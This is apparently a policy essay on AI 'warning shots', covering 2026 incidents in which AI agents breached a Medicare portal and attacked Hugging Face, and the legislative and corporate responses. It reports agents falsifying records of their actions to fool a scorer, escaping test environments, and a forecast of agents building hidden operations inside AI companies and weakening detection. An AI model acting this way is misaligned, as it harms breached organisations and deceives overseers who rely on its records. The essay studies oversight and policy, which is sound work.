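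The Medicare breach happened on 19 June and took much longer to come out. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August but didn't email the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The prime minister complained about the delay, as Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*.

More capable agents may be better at avoiding discovery. The agents in the Hugging Face attack looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small falsifications. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, but people would read the same records.

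Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) and thinks it may be the last one this clear. She thinks that within about six months, agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. They could then bring more capable models into it and weaken the systems meant to detect them. This is one person's forecast, and an agent able to do this might never try. But if she is right, v falls as AI gets closer to being able to do irreversible harm, so most of the useful warnings will come early.

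### What the incidents changed

The clearest changes were at OpenAI and in Australia. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologized to members of the Australian parliament and described new internal measures against rogue agents (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). The Australian government set up a taskforce and carried out a rapid review. The Medicare portal breach also strengthened the government's case for the AI safety legislation it plans to introduce in 2027.

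Several legal actions and inquiries also refer to incidents directly:

- California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the Hugging Face attack foreseeable, according to the *Los Angeles Times*.
- Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack for a planned Senate investigation, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.
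- The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, sought documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News.
- The European Commission plans formal investigations of both companies, whose agents had got out of test environments, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters cited in December.

The attack's effect on Congress is harder to determine. Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) appeared the day after OpenAI's admission and asked whether regulation would finally follow. A day later, six House members introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would require the most advanced developers to undergo audits by independent auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*.

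The bill's main sponsors already had the text ready, which may explain its speed better than a reaction to the attack does. The text came from a larger draft they had already released, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* puts the time from draft to bill at seven weeks. Other lawmakers introduced the AI Kill Switch Act just before the attack, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026). That act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after an incident.

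Political attitudes had also been changing for months. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unusual hacking ability. The attack may have won support for existing proposals, but there is little evidence that it led to new ones.

None of the federal bills has become law. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Kennedy proposed an AI kill switch and Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, but senators expected none of the bills to move (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

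The proposals have become stronger since then. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Both break-ins fit that description well, though they may not have inspired the provision.

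The White House chose to work with companies instead of regulating them. In September it issued an executive order and announced an industry accord (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary framework for self-regulation. In December, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

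These commitments could take effect long before any new law, but they are voluntary, so companies can abandon them. It is also unclear what prompted them, because the accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's admission and five months after the Mythos announcement.

A warning is less useful if the response is slow. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If it became law in January 2027, most of it would take effect in July 2028, after the date by which the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher. In the model, an incident helps only if the response begins before the interval T ends. If a law takes two years from the incident to enforcement, only incidents in the first three years of the five-year interval count in the hardware-limited case, and the chance of a useful warning falls from 33% to 21%. In a six-month interval, such a law would come too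 late, and only emergency powers or changes within companies could take effect in time.

### Whether governments learn from disasters

The best-known sceptical argument about warning shots comes from Nate Soares's *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change the Picture Much* (2022), which treats the COVID-19 pandemic as a practice run. The pandemic killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet governments did not agree to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Such research has few defenders and little commercial value, while AI has enormous commercial value and the case for expecting it to cause a catastrophe is more abstract. Soares argues that since governments didn't manage to ban this research, they won't manage the harder problem of AI.

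Readers replied that governments sometimes fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. Nuclear weapons have spread slowly, for example, although many countries had much stronger reasons to want them than anyone has to want gain-of-function research. But the great powers had the motive and leverage to stop smaller countries from getting them. Another reader recalled Anders Sandberg's finding that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them, but people do want AI.

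COVID-19 may also be a poor comparison because nobody could prove that a laboratory had caused it. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* argues that if the media could blame millions of deaths on a large technology company's AI lab, governments would come close to shutting AI research down. The events of 2026 don't test this prediction because the Hugging Face attack, for which OpenAI admitted responsibility, killed no one.

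A shock can also produce a fast response in the wrong direction. Less than a year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Congress passed a law that put billions of dollars into American education. By 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled, according to *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*. The United States responded to Sputnik by competing harder, and it might do the same after an AI attack that it blamed on China. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, also warns that people's response to a clear warning might backfire.

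Soares mainly discussed governments, but warning shots can also persuade researchers and companies. Some of his readers thought this was the main use of warning shots, which could show that the danger is real, draw more people into alignment research, and help safety staff get companies to adopt particular methods.

The response in 2026 fits this narrower hope best. OpenAI changed its practices within months, while Congress passed no legislation in response. Soares's scepticism about legislation has held up so far, though by early December less than five months had passed since the attack. However, he seems to have been too pessimistic about political attention, since incidents with modest direct damage led to several official inquiries.

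### Preparing for the next incident

Preparation can help outsiders find out about more incidents and can make a useful response more likely. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, says voluntary reports from AI companies have proved insufficient. She wants mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate, more information about how companies use AI internally, and government response plans ready before the next major incident.

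If OpenAI had found the Medicare breach on 12 August and the law had required it to report within 72 hours, Australia would have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The deadline would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach. To shorten those, companies would have to check their agents' records sooner.

Governments also need someone to receive the report. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A dedicated contact for AI incidents would cost little and could save a week, which matters more if takeoff lasts months instead of years.

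After an incident is reported, METR wants independent researchers to find the cause, including which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs had reinforced the bad behaviour, and to assess whether the company's planned fix would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

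The Hugging Face investigation depended on OpenAI's cooperation, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. Wijk and colleagues say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. The next company investigated may be less cooperative. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* suggested that the law should require outside investigations of incidents above a set severity, giving investigators the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash.

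Finally, governments have to prepare policies before they need them. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act were able to act within two days of OpenAI's admission because they had already written the text. Governments could also agree in advance which incidents would trigger a halt to a model's use or a temporary limit on compute. If takeoff is fast, the most useful part of the SAFE AI Act would therefore be its emergency powers, which would take effect almost immediately.

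Suppose such preparation meant that outsiders saw 90% of incidents and that 15% of those changed decisions. The chance of at least one warning shot would rise from 33% to 74% when hardware is the limit, but only from 1.5% to 13% when algorithms are. A plan that waits for a clear warning would therefore still usually fail when algorithms are the limit, which is also when the danger arrives fastest. It would be safer to treat the break-ins of 2026 as the warning and not rely on a later one.
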